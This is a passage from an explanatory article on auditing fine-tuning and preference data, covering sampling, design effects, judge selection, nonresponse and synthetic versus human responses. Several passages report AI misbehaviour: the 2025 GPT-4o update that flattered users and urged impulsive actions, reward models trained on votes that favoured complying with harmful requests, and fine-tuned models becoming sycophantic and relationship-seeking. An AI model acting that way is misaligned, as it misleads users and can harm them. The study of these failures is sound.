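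Some repeated prompts are legitimate. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports high rates of duplicate prompts in Chatbot Arena (later LMArena), within and between months, and suggests that some are just common questions. If the dataset is meant to represent the real mix of requests, the auditor should discard automated copies and keep repeats from different users.

Two sets of prompts can have the same category shares and still differ. Suh and Chang trained a classifier to identify which of their seven datasets a conversation came from, using only the user's messages. It was right 53 percent of the time, compared with 14 percent for random guessing. For three pairs of datasets, they then selected subsets with the same mix of tasks, topics, follow-up requests and lengths. Accuracy fell by only 3 to 6 points and remained above 74 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. An auditor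 can run the same test on a dataset's prompts and a sample of real requests. High accuracy shows that the two sets differ but not whether the difference matters, so the auditor should read the prompts that the classifier identifies most confidently.

### What the pairs can teach

The auditor can check response coverage in instruction data in much the same way, by sorting a sample of answers into the kinds that the target accepts. Preference pairs need another approach, because a label only carries information about how two responses differ. Movva and colleagues call such a difference a measurable preference.

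The reward formula shows why. Let *z* be 1 if a response recommends contacting the licensing authority and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the reward is *βz* plus a score *s* for everything else about the response. The formula uses only the difference between the two rewards:

$$r_A - r_B = \beta(z_A - z_B) + (s_A - s_B)$$

If both responses recommend the authority, or neither does, the first term is zero and the label carries no information about *β*. If the two responses differ on this point in 600 of a dataset's 60,000 pairs, only those 600 labels carry information about *β*.

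Counting the values that appear in a dataset won't expose this gap. Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024), in *Value Imprint*, sorted examples into seven classes of values. Five annotators labelled 6,501 examples from HH-RLHF, and a classifier trained on their labels sorted all of HH-RLHF and two other datasets. These are the two largest classes overall and the smallest:

| Value class | HH-RLHF, chosen | HH-RLHF, rejected | WebGPT Comparisons | Alpaca GPT-4 |
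|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wisdom and knowledge | 33.84% | 33.71% | 78.17% | 66.56% |
| Information seeking | 31.71% | 31.82% | 5.67% | 26.45% |
| Justice, human and animal rights | 1.76% | 1.76% | 0.04% | 0.17% |

Based on these figures, all three datasets seem to have little material about justice. The figures don't show which values the HH-RLHF labels favor, because the results for the chosen and rejected sides are almost identical. The two responses in most pairs may express the same class of values. However, the classifier may often have read the same text twice, since it reads at most 128 tokens and both sides of a pair share the whole conversation before the last reply.

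The classes are also closer to topics than to values. A question about where to get a flu vaccination counts as information seeking, and one about which branch of the military has the most personnel counts as wisdom. Each example gets a single class, so an answer that weighs independence against safety can't count for both. Human reviewers checked 500 classifications and found 84 percent correct. With that error rate, a share of 0.04 percent, about eight examples, is too small to trust.

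Movva and colleagues' method, which they named What's In My Human Feedback, analyses the difference between the two responses directly. It has four steps:

1. Convert each response into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and subtract one response's embedding from the other's.
2. Train a sparse autoencoder on these differences. This is a small neural network that has to reconstruct each difference from a few internal features. Movva and colleagues gave it 32 features per dataset, of which about four are active for an average pair.
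3. Describe the features in words. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and writes a description such as "uses emojis". Another model then marks which response fits the description better in 300 further pairs. The description is kept only if these marks correlate significantly with the feature.
4. Estimate how each feature is related to the labels, using a logistic regression that controls for length.

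The regression in the last step is

$$\Pr(A \text{ chosen}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma \ell)$$

where *z<sub>j</sub>* is the strength of feature *j* in the pair, *ℓ* is the difference in word count, and *σ* converts the sum into a probability. Without the length term, headings might seem popular merely because responses with headings are longer and judges like long responses. The first three steps need no labels, so a developer can run them on candidate pairs before paying anyone to judge.

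The features capture much of what can be predicted about the labels, though not all of it. Their average AUC was 0.672, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while a reward model trained on the responses themselves scored 0.766. Of 5,000 explanations that annotators wrote for their choices, 60 percent matched at least one of the pair's active features, compared with 33 percent for randomly chosen inactive ones.

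The method can miss some differences between responses. Movva and colleagues excluded mathematics and coding questions because embeddings are unlikely to show whether an answer is correct. Because the method uses only 32 features, a rare but important difference may not get its own feature. An auditor who cares about a particular value should also test for it directly by having annotators or an AI judge mark which response in each pair of an audit sample shows more of it.

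Movva and colleagues' comparison of two datasets shows how much the source of the responses matters. In both PRISM and Community Alignment, annotators were asked to start conversations about values. PRISM's responses were sampled independently from 21 models, while Community Alignment's came from one model that was asked to write several responses at once representing diverse values. PRISM's responses differed mostly in tone and in whether the model engaged with the subject. The feature for declining to give an opinion on a controversial topic appeared in 20 percent of the data. In Community Alignment, the style was fairly constant and the responses differed in content, with some giving practical steps and others advice on mindset. For the question about the father, a model could learn whether to take a side from pairs like PRISM's and which side to take from pairs like Community Alignment's.

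But asking for diversity can produce irrelevant material. In Community Alignment, emphasizing sustainability lowered a response's chance of winning by 34 percentage points, apparently because sustainability had little to do with those prompts. Movva and colleagues warn that a reward model trained on these preferences could also penalize sustainability in responses to prompts where the environment does matter.

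### Whether different models give different answers

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), the study that introduced Community Alignment, offers an explanation for why one model produced more varied content than 21. The study surveyed 15,000 people, in representative samples from five countries, about everyday chatbot requests. Participants chose among responses that differed along two dimensions from research on world values. One runs from traditional to secular-rational values, and the other from survival values, meaning economic and physical security, to self-expression.

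In every country, people's choices were spread across both dimensions, from traditional to secular and from survival to self-expressive values. When 21 models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all their scores fell in the secular and self-expressive corner, which contained 41 percent of the human scores. Sets of four independently sampled responses included at least one traditional response 15 percent of the time and at least one reflecting survival values 30 percent of the time. Asking a model for four responses "that represent diverse values" raised these figures to 60 and 53 percent.

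Zhang and colleagues then tested what models could learn from each kind of response by training two Llama models to favour each of the four values in turn, using PRISM's prompts. When the candidate responses were independent samples, whether from one model or from 21, the fine-tuned models beat the originals only about half the time, close to chance. When the candidates came from one model asked to express diverse values, the fine-tuned models won about 70 to 90 percent of comparisons. The same AI judge labelled the training pairs and scored the results, so human judges might see a smaller change.

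A developer can also deliberately generate contrasting responses for each pair. For *PLURAL* (2026), a generator model wrote one response that fitted a survey participant's answers and another that took a plausible but contrasting stance.

Models also resemble each other beyond these two dimensions. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 open-ended prompts to 25 models, drew 50 responses per prompt from each model, and compared the responses' embeddings. In 79 percent of cases, one model's responses to a prompt had an average similarity above 0.8, where 1 means identical. Responses from different models had average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Jiang and colleagues warn that mixing models may not provide real diversity.

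These numbers make the models look more alike than they are. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found that responses to the same prompt have a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 even when they express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The original study's pairs still had a similarity above 0.8 two to three times as often as these different-idea pairs, so some convergence remains. Neither study has a human baseline. In Schaeffer and colleagues' sample of 750 metaphors about time, 80 percent used a river, and nobody knows how often people would. The survey by Zhang and colleagues is stronger evidence for an auditor because it compares what models write with what people choose.

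### How many independent responses a dataset contains

Survey researchers face a similar problem when they interview many people in a few villages. Neighbours resemble each other, so each extra interview in the same village adds less information than an interview somewhere new. The design effect measures the loss:

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (b - 1)\rho$$

In a fine-tuning dataset, *b* is the number of responses from each generator model and *ρ* is the correlation between responses from the same generator. Dividing the total number of responses by the design effect gives the number of independent responses that would be equally informative.

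Suppose a developer wants to estimate what share of answers to questions like the one about the father would involve an outside authority, averaged over all the models it might have used. The dataset has 60,000 responses, 20,000 from each of three generators, and *ρ* is 0.02. If the average share is near 50 percent, even this small *ρ* means that individual generators' shares typically differ from the average by about 7 percentage points. The design effect is 1 + 19,999 × 0.02, or about 401, so the 60,000 responses give about as much precision as 150 independent ones. The margin of error is 8 percentage points, compared with 0.4 if the calculation ignored the generators.

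| Generators | Responses from each | Total responses | Design effect | Equivalent independent responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 300 | 3 | 101 |
| 3 | 20,000 | 60,000 | 401 | 150 |
| 3 | 200,000 | 600,000 | 4,001 | 150 |
| 12 | 5,000 | 60,000 | 101 | 594 |

With three generators, the effective sample size cannot exceed 3/0.02, or 150, however many rows the developer adds. Spreading the same 60,000 responses over twelve generators roughly quadruples the effective sample size.

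The calculation assumes that the generators contribute equally and are a random draw from the models of interest. But developers usually pick generators for quality or price, and several may have learned from the same data. The correlation also differs between questions, and three generators are too few to estimate it well. The figure of 150 applies to one average and doesn't mean that a model would learn as much from 150 examples, since 60,000 different prompts can still teach it about thousands of situations.

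Adding generators helps more than adding rows when generators disagree on the point in question and each has already supplied many responses. If responses from the same generator have a correlation of 0.02, 50 responses from each already give about half of the maximum effective sample size. In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, Schaffelder and Gatt (2025) fine-tuned Llama models on answers to the same questions, either from a Llama model alone or from four different models. The models trained on four sources were better at predicting human-written text. Part of the gain may come from reducing the share of Llama's own writing, because the single source was always a Llama model too.

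New rows are more useful when they cover situations the dataset lacks, but repeating the same process may not produce such rows. *Right Destination, Wrong Journey* (2026) reports that larger samples of synthetic counselling conversations do not necessarily show more of the ways real clients recover.

Neither remedy fixes a gap that all the generators share, such as a lack of traditional answers. The developer has to ask for those answers explicitly, as Zhang and colleagues did, or get people to write them.

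## Checking who judged and which answers are missing

The target for the family-advice dataset is the judgments of adults in Canada, with people over 75 included in proportion to their numbers. To check whether the labels come from such people, an auditor needs to know how the developer recruited the judges, where they live, which languages they speak and what they know about the subject.

The auditor also needs to know how many labels each judge supplied, because judges who supply more labels have more influence on the model. Suppose 240 of 300 judges live in Canada, but the other 60 work on the project full time and supply 12,000 of the 20,000 labels. Judges in Canada then make up 80 percent of the judges but supply only 40 percent of the labels. Heavy workloads also make the labels less informative about the public, through the same design effect that applies to generator models. If 40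 judges give 500 labels each, and labels from the same judge have a correlation of 0.05, the 20,000 labels estimate an average about as precisely as 770 independent ones.

Careful recruitment narrows the gap between the judges and the target population but rarely closes it. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people through Prolific, a company that pays people to take part in online studies. They ran 33 separate country studies, with quotas to keep the countries with the most active workers from dominating, and matched samples of 300 people each in the UK and the US to census figures. The participants were still disproportionately White, Western and educated. They also all spoke English, so a Canadian dataset built this way would have no judges who speak only French.

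Weights can correct some of the imbalance. In the rural-heavy panel from the earlier example, rural people are three-quarters of the judges but half of the public, so each rural label gets a weight of 0.5/0.75, or 0.67, and each urban label a weight of 2. Weighting lowers the share preferring the gentler response from 70 percent to the correct 60 percent. It also reduces precision, so 2,000 labels with these weights give an estimate about as precise as 1,500 equally weighted labels would.

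A developer can weight only on characteristics it recorded, and Eckman and colleagues warn that some crowdworkers give false answers about themselves to protect their privacy. The Facebook vaccination survey did not weight on education, and according to *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, people with no education beyond high school made up 21 percent of its weighted sample but 39 percent of US adults. These people were less likely to have had the vaccine, so the missing weight raised the survey's estimate of uptake. The Census Bureau's survey did weight on education and race but still overestimated uptake by 14 percentage points, so its respondents must have differed from the public in other ways or misreported.

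### How differently groups judge

An unbalanced panel biases the result only if its groups judge differently. When two groups make up the public, the bias is the over-representation of one group times the difference between the groups' averages. The rural share of the rural-heavy panel is 25 percentage points too high, and the groups differ by 40 points, so the bias is 0.25 × 40, or 10 points. If the groups differed by only 4 points, the bias would be 1 point, and finding urban judges would hardly be worth the money.

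Several studies have measured such differences. When Kirk and colleagues ranked PRISM's 21 models by participants' ratings, one model ranked seven places lower among people in Asia than overall, and another ranked seven places higher among people in Africa. Some of this is probably chance, because the ranking of the top ten models also changed considerably between random samples of 100 people. Kirk and colleagues also let random groups of 100 people choose a model for everyone. Groups of White Americans chose models that suited the US population as a whole slightly better than the models representative groups chose, but suited non-White people worse.

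In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) used a much larger sample of 23,404 people in the US and UK, who compared 28 models. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. One model came first among Americans under 35 and tenth among Britons aged 55 and over. But many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable, so a small difference in opinion could move them several places.

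Differences between judges can also carry over into a trained model. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 people in the US and Germany to rate responses to prompts about gender. Men rated the responses 18 percent less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them 27 percent more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants 44 percent more than White participants did. These figures come from an ordinal regression, so they are presumably changes in odds, not scale points. Ali and colleagues then fine-tuned seven models on equal numbers of ratings from each group. Models trained on women's ratings scored 3.5 percentage points lower for toxicity than those trained on men's, and the political and ethnic differences in emotional awareness were each about 5 points.

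All three studies recruited through Prolific, so none of them can show how people who never sign up for paid studies would judge. Petrova and her co-authors work at Prolific.

Other work finds that demographics explain little. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), people labelled social media posts about a US election. The strongest association between a demographic trait and a label was between political ideology and marking a post as speculation, at 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1, and most others were much weaker. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) attributes 92 percent of the variance in sexism labels to the tweets themselves, leaving 8 percent for demographics and everything else. Age and gender made no significant difference there, but the odds that a Black annotator would call a tweet sexist were 5.5 times those for a White annotator.

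In the most direct test, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025, *Beyond Demographics*) combined five datasets with 147,297 ratings from 2,614 people, on matters such as politeness and offensiveness, and trained a model to predict each person's rating. For people whose other ratings were in the training data, adding age, gender, race and education helped a little, and adding an ID number helped far more. For people not in the training data, neither was better than using the text alone. The small gain from demographics came mostly from people with a unique combination of traits, for whom the description worked like an ID number.

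Both sets of results can be true, because groups can differ on average while their members disagree among themselves. Agreement on toxicity within the groups that Ali and colleagues studied was only 0.33 to 0.44, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. One 78-year-old judge therefore can't represent everyone over 75, and the dataset needs many judges of that age. An auditor should also compare the judges with the target population on experience closer to the subject, such as whether they have cared for an elderly parent or had to give up driving.

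### Answers that never reach the file

Even with suitable judges, some of the answers a developer asks for will be missing from the finished dataset. In fine-tuning data this happens in ways that a pollster would not always recognize as nonresponse:

| Missing answer | How it is lost | What the file may then lack |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal by the generator | A script deletes rows in which the generator declined to answer | Sensitive topics, and examples of when refusing is right |
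| Skipped item | A judge passes over a pair, or a response never loads | Long, difficult or upsetting pairs |
| Tie | The developer drops pairs that a judge called equal | Evidence that a difference does not matter to people |
| Removed annotator | A quality check rejects everything the person did | People who write briefly or misread the instructions |
| Disagreement | The developer keeps only pairs on which judges agree | Contested questions |

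The damage depends on how many answers are missing and how different they are:

$$\text{nonresponse bias} = \text{missing share} \times (\text{mean of those who answered} - \text{mean of the missing})$$

Suppose 30 percent of the pairs about elderly drivers have no label. Judges preferred the gentler response in 80 percent of the labelled pairs but would have preferred it in only 50 percent of the unlabelled ones. The complete set would have given 71 percent, so the missing labels create an upward bias of 0.30 × (80 − 50), or 9 percentage points.

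An auditor doesn't know the 50 percent in advance, so the complete figure could be anywhere from 56 percent, if the missing labels all went against the gentler response, to 86 percent, if they all favoured it. Labelling a random 200 of the missing pairs would narrow this range considerably.

When few answers are missing, the formula alone can show that they would have changed the results very little. In the study by Petrova and colleagues, an AI monitor warned participants who typed single words or pasted the same message repeatedly, and the researchers removed anyone with three warnings, which was less than 1.6 percent of participants. If those people would have supplied a similar share of the judgments, including them could not have changed any percentage in the results by more than about 1.6 points.

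In the same study, participants called a tie in 10 percent of comparisons when asked for an overall winner, and in 65 percent when asked which model was better on trust, ethics and safety. Petrova and colleagues suggest that ordinary conversations seldom raise safety issues, so people had little to compare. If a developer drops the ties on trust, ethics and safety and one model wins 70 percent of the remaining comparisons, the file overstates the preference for that model by 13 points, because counting each tie as half a win would give 57 percent. Older people also called more ties overall, 12.5 percent of comparisons for those aged 55 and over against 9.7 percent for those under 35, so dropping ties makes a panel slightly younger. A developer can keep the ties by fitting a version of the Bradley–Terry model with a tie as a third outcome, as Petrova and colleagues did.

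Many labelling screens don't let labellers decline to answer. Survey researchers have long disagreed about whether to offer a "don't know" option. Some regard it as an easy way to avoid thinking, and others as an honest answer that a survey should record. Eckman and colleagues describe an experiment in which half of the labellers had a "don't know" option. Fewer than 3 percent chose it, and the overall distribution of labels did not change. In another study they describe, labellers could mark a case as uncertain. They did so more often for some genres of text, and the model trained on the labels had trouble with the same genres.

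Under forced choice, judges with no opinion still produce labels, and nobody can tell these from real preferences. Suppose 20 percent of judges have no view about the two responses to the driving question, and 75 percent of the rest prefer the gentler one. If the undecided judges choose at random, the recorded share preferring the gentler response is 70 percent. If they all choose the response on the left and that is the gentler one, the share is 80 percent. Counting empty cells will not reveal this error because the missing opinions have been recorded as preferences, which turns nonresponse into measurement error.

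Dropping disagreements can remove most of a dataset. In the study by Ali and colleagues, an average of three people rated each response, and their ratings differed in 85.3 percent of cases. The researchers trained models on the toxicity ratings after handling disagreement in five ways, and an AI judge scored the results:

| Treatment of disagreement | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
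| Average the ratings | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| One rater's answer | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous cases | −0.039 |

The unanimous set did worst partly because it was so small. Size is a weaker explanation for the majority vote's result, because averaging also leaves one row per response and did almost as well as keeping every rating. Averaging retains some of the opinion of a lone rater who found a response toxic, which a majority vote discards. Neutral ratings were also informative. Models trained on a five-point scale improved by 0.242, compared with 0.198 for those trained on a two-point scale without the neutral answers.

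### When users decide whether to judge

The developer of a public chat service can collect judgments from its users for almost nothing, but the users decide whether to judge, on which requests and how often. Petrova and colleagues criticize voting sites such as LMArena, where visitors judge answers to their own requests, because the voters are anonymous and self-selected, and often vote after very little interaction.

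The 31-point penalty for refusals was the largest effect of any feature that Movva and colleagues extracted from LMArena's data. In the examples where this feature was strongest, they saw that one model correctly refused a harmful request while the other often complied, and voters overwhelmingly chose the one that complied. Avoiding sexual content also carried a 14-point penalty, which remained after they removed every pair that contained an explicit refusal.

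They then tested how much these votes affect a model trained on them. A reward model trained on the original data picked the safe response in only 8.9 percent of the safety questions on a standard test, where guessing would give 25 percent. They swapped the chosen and rejected responses in the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest and trained the reward model again. Its safety score rose to 46.2 percent, which is the reported gain of 37 percentage points. Scores for other abilities, including mathematics and following instructions, stayed within the original margin of error. The swap removed a strong bias toward unsafe responses, but the retrained model still failed more than half of the safety questions, so the data was still not a good source of safety training.

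Self-selection may not be the main cause of those votes. PRISM's participants were recruited and paid, and they also gave refusals lower scores, though mostly on controversial questions rather than harmful ones. People presumably want answers to their own requests. If so, even a representative panel judging its own requests would vote against refusals, and the developer would need different judges or a written safety policy.

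OpenAI had a similar problem with ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. On April 24 and 25, 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, one of ChatGPT's models, that made the model sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday, April 27, the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

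The update had added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under an answer. In what it calls an early assessment, OpenAI says it believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Neither account isolates the effect of the buttons, and the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data.

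OpenAI's standard evaluations of the new model looked good, but none of them measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the model, as would be expected if it had been trained partly on users' approval. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called wrong.

OpenAI doesn't say what share of answers users rate. If it is 1 percent, then 99 percent of the judgments are missing, and by the nonresponse formula the bias is almost as large as the difference between rated and unrated answers. Getting every user to rate answers might not have helped much, however. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, fine-tuned a model on the ratings of PRISM's participants and invited them back two years later to try the models without knowing which was which. The 530 who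 returned preferred the fine-tuned model to the original, and adapting it to each person's own ratings added little. But the fine-tuned models were also more sycophantic, wordier and more likely to seek a relationship with the user, even though the ratings came from a diverse, paid sample. This points to a validity error, because approving of an answer in the moment is different from judging that it was good.

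### What a weak correlation does to a large dataset

Xiao-Li Meng's formula shows how little self-selection it takes to spoil a large set of judgments:

$$\bar{Y}_n - \bar{Y}_N = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{N-n}{n}} \times \sigma$$

The left side is the error, which is the average of the *n* recorded judgments minus the average of all *N* possible judgments. The standard deviation *σ* measures how much the *N* judgments vary. The data defect correlation, *ρ*, is the correlation across all *N* between a judgment's value and whether it was recorded.

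Suppose people read 10 million answers on a chat service and rate 100,000 of them. Suppose also that half of all the answers would please their readers, which makes the standard deviation 0.5, and that the correlation is 0.01. The error is then 0.01 × √99 × 0.5, or about 5 percentage points. A random sample of about 100 answers would typically have an error of that size.

A correlation of 0.01 sounds negligible, and the behaviour behind it is easy to overlook. It arises if readers rate 11 of every 1,000 answers that please them and 9 of every 1,000 that don't. Doubling both rates would double the number of ratings, but 55 percent of them would still be positive. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* estimates that in April 2021 the Facebook survey's weekly responses, about 250,000 of them, were worth fewer than 10 randomly sampled ones.

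In *Big data, big problems*, Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021) object to this use of the formula. They helped run the Facebook survey and agree that it overestimated vaccination. Their main objection is that the formula assumes every recorded answer is true. An analyst who works backwards from a survey's total error to the correlation will therefore blame selection for errors that may have another source.

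They give two examples, both in a population where half the people are vaccinated. In one, an interviewer questions a perfectly random sample but is so intimidating that everyone claims to be vaccinated. The calculated correlation is large, although selection caused none of the error. In the other, only vaccinated people respond, and a confusing question leads half of them to answer incorrectly. The survey estimate is the correct 50 percent and the calculated correlation is close to zero, although both the selection and the question were terrible.

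The correlation can change even when people's behaviour does not. Reinhart and Tibshirani show that it would have risen as vaccination spread, even if each person's chance of responding had stayed the same. The correlation also concerns only the error in an overall average. They calculate that the Facebook survey ranked US states by vaccination rate as well as a random sample of nearly 4,000 people would have in late March 2021, and as well as one of 15,000 to 20,000 by summer.

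Their point about rankings matters for preference data because a reward model learns from comparisons. If the users who rate answers are equally generous to all of them, the generosity cancels out when a developer compares two answers, but any extra generosity toward flattering answers biases the comparison toward those answers.

An auditor can find the source of an error by recruiting a random sample of the people named in the target and splitting it at random. One half answers the question the original judges saw, and the other answers a better question, such as which response they would want a relative to receive. Suppose the dataset's labels favour the gentler response 80 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for the half given the original question and 64 percent for the half given the better one. About 9 points of the error then come from who judged and which answers are missing,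 and about 7 from the question. With 1,000 people in each half, judging one random pair each, the margin of error on the 7 points is about 4.

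## Checking the responses that models wrote

A pollster usually can't verify what respondents say they think, but an auditor can check much of what a generator model wrote. The model's answer to the question about the 81-year-old father might falsely claim that every Canadian driver must retake the road test at 80, when each province sets its own rules. It might avoid the question by telling the user to see a doctor, or simply agree if the user adds that two small collisions are nothing to worry about. Even a good answer can have the generator's own style, with five headings and an offer of more help, and SFT trains a model to copy that style along with the advice.

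### Grading a sample of answers

A simple random sample would show how common such faults are overall, but it would contain few answers on rare topics or from a generator that wrote little of the dataset. The auditor can avoid this by splitting the dataset by generator and topic and drawing a random sample from each group. Suppose the family-advice dataset has 50,000 answers from two generators, and graders check 150 from each of four groups for false statements:

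| Group | Answers in the dataset | Share of the dataset | False answers among 150 | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator A, routine questions | 36,000 | 72% | 6 | 4% |
| Generator A, contested questions | 4,000 | 8% | 18 | 12% |
| Generator B, routine questions | 9,000 | 18% | 12 | 8% |
| Generator B, contested questions | 1,000 | 2% | 45 | 30% |

Pooling the 600 graded answers gives an error rate of 13.5 percent, which greatly overstates the rate for the whole dataset because a quarter of the sample comes from the worst 2 percent of the dataset. Weighting each group's error rate by its share of the dataset gives 5.9 percent, with a margin of error of 2.4 percentage points. A simple random sample of 600 would include only about 12 of B's answers to contested questions, too few to estimate their error rate well.

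Graders should not know which generator wrote an answer. To find false statements, they split the answer into separate claims and look each one up. They also open every cited source to check that it exists and supports the claim. Then they score the answer separately on each condition in the written target, because pleasant prose could make up for a missing condition in an overall mark out of ten. The conditions include whether the answer weighs the father's independence against other people's safety, leaves the decision to the user, and mentions danger to others where the developer's policy requires it.

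B may have received harder questions, so the table does not show that B is the worse generator. The auditor can test whether it is by having both answer the same 200 prompts. Suppose both are right on 150, only A on 32, only B on 8, and neither on 10. A then leads by 24 prompts, or 12 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 6 points.

Agreeableness is harder to see in a single answer, because the user may be right. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) measured it by how much a model's answers to factual questions changed when the user voiced a correct or an incorrect belief. An auditor who can still run the generator can do the same by asking about the licensing rules neutrally, asking again as a user who has them wrong, and comparing the answers.

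Simple counts can reveal a generator's style. Schaffelder and Gatt had 12 models answer questions from a human-written dataset. The models' answers were on average three times as long as the human ones and overlapped more in wording. DeepSeek-V3's answers were about 60 percent longer than Command R+'s.

### Model-written and human-written data compared

Among early instruction datasets, Self-Instruct and Alpaca (2023) relied on model-generated examples, while LIMA (2023) used 1,000 carefully chosen examples, mostly written by people. The projects also differed in prompts, dataset size and base model, so comparing them can't show whether people or models should write the responses.

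Schaffelder and Gatt came closer to testing that question in isolation, because they compared answers from people as well as answers from one model and from four models. They trained Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, using the same training settings for every set of answers. They did not equalize the length of the answers, so length may explain some of the effects.

One outcome was self-preference, which is how much a model favours Llama's summaries of news articles over other summaries, with 0 meaning no favouritism. The 8B model scored 0.26 before fine-tuning, about −0.01 after training on human answers, 0.16 after training on answers from four models, and 0.19 after training on answers from Llama alone. The human answers were clearly better for a developer who plans to use the model as a judge.

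Training on either human or synthetic answers weakened the models' safeguards against harmful requests, but only training on human answers also lowered the quality of their responses. Preserving quality has a downside, because a well-written harmful answer is easier to use. The quality scores also came from Llama 3.1 70B, which strongly preferred model-written summaries to human ones in the same study, so that preference may explain part of the gap.

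It also matters who wrote the prompts. *Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2025) compares real users' prompts with synthetic ones, using the same number of examples and the same model to answer both. On MT-Bench, which an AI judge scores out of 10, Llama 3.1 8B scored 6.20 when trained on 49,052 examples with human prompts and 5.61 when trained on as many with synthetic prompts. With 200,000 examples of each kind, the scores were 6.50 and 5.82. Because models wrote all the answers, these results are evidence for collecting prompts from people but not for paying them to write answers.

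Training on synthetic data sometimes gives better results than training on human data. *Can Synthetic Query Rewrites Capture User Intent Better than Humans* (2025) concerns a narrow task, turning a follow-up question such as "and when was that?" into a complete search query. Flan-T5-large, a model with about 0.8 billion parameters, did 7 percent better on average when trained on synthetic rewrites instead of human ones, and a second system, ConvGQR, did 17 percent better.

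In *Distilling Empathy from Large Language Models* (2025), a large model rewrote existing answers to be more empathetic, and Llama 3.1 8B was trained on the results. Rewriting model-written answers consistently produced better training data than rewriting human-written ones. One suggested reason is that the large model understood model-written text better. After SFT followed by DPO, the trained Llama model beat the original in more than 90 percent of comparisons.

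None of these outcomes measures fidelity to the family-advice target. A rewritten search query either finds the right document or doesn't, so a higher score on that task is close to what the developer wants. But an answer about the father could score well on empathy by soothing the user, even if it never mentions other people on the road. Suppose a model trained on synthetic answers scores 6.6 on a general test and meets every condition of the target on 61 percent of new family questions, while one trained on human answers scores 6.1 and meets them on 74 percent. The developer should choose the human answers, although comparing only the general test scores would favor the synthetic ones.

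### Weak responses that still teach

The quality of each answer matters less for preference pairs than for instruction data, as Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, found when they removed every response by a comparatively strong model from UltraFeedback, a popular preference dataset. The remaining responses all came from models weaker than the Llama models they went on to train. These are average scores on eight benchmarks:

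| Training | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 63.9 |
| SFT on the chosen responses | 54.0 | 56.1 |
| DPO on the pairs | 59.0 | 64.5 |

Training a model to prefer the chosen responses over worse ones improved it, even though training it to imitate those same responses made it worse. Geng and colleagues use the term "delta learning" for learning from the difference in quality between paired responses.

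In a small experiment, DPO greatly amplified a slight formatting difference between chosen and rejected answers. Llama 3.2 3B normally wrote 5.9 bold section headings per answer. SFT on answers with three headings reduced that to 4.4. DPO on pairs in which the chosen answer had three headings and the rejected one had two raised it to 81.1, so that nearly every word became a heading. Swapping the chosen and rejected answers reduced the number to 1.1, and using pairs with three headings in both answers left it almost unchanged.

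The effect also holds in realistic training. The preference data for Tülu 3, an open recipe, came from strong models and included about $10,000 worth of scoring by GPT-4o. Geng and colleagues used no judge and marked every response from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model as chosen and every response from a 1.5-billion-parameter one as rejected. Their data raised an 8B model's average on 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for the original data.

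They also proved a version of the result for logistic regression, a simple yes-or-no classifier. Let *α* be 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for one that guesses. A student with skill *α*<sub>0</sub> trains to prefer the labels of a teacher with skill *α<sub>c</sub>* over those of a worse teacher with skill *α<sub>r</sub>*. The useful part of the training signal is

$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2)$$

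Suppose the student is right 70 percent of the time (*α*<sub>0</sub> = 0.6), one teacher 60 percent (0.3) and the other 53 percent (0.1). The useful part is (0.3 − 0.1) × (1 − 0.6²), or about 0.13, which is positive even though both teachers are worse than the student. The teachers' mistakes add noise, but in a model with many parameters they rarely align with the student's own mistakes. The student therefore improves if training stops before it learns the noise.

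This is a reason not to discard a pair just because both responses are mediocre. An auditor should grade both responses in each sampled pair and report the average difference between the grades as well as their average level. Training on pairs that differ in quality does not always improve a model, though. When Geng and colleagues marked responses from a 72-billion-parameter model as chosen over those from 32- or 14-billion-parameter models, the trained model got worse, perhaps because DPO was lowering the probability of responses that were better than its own.

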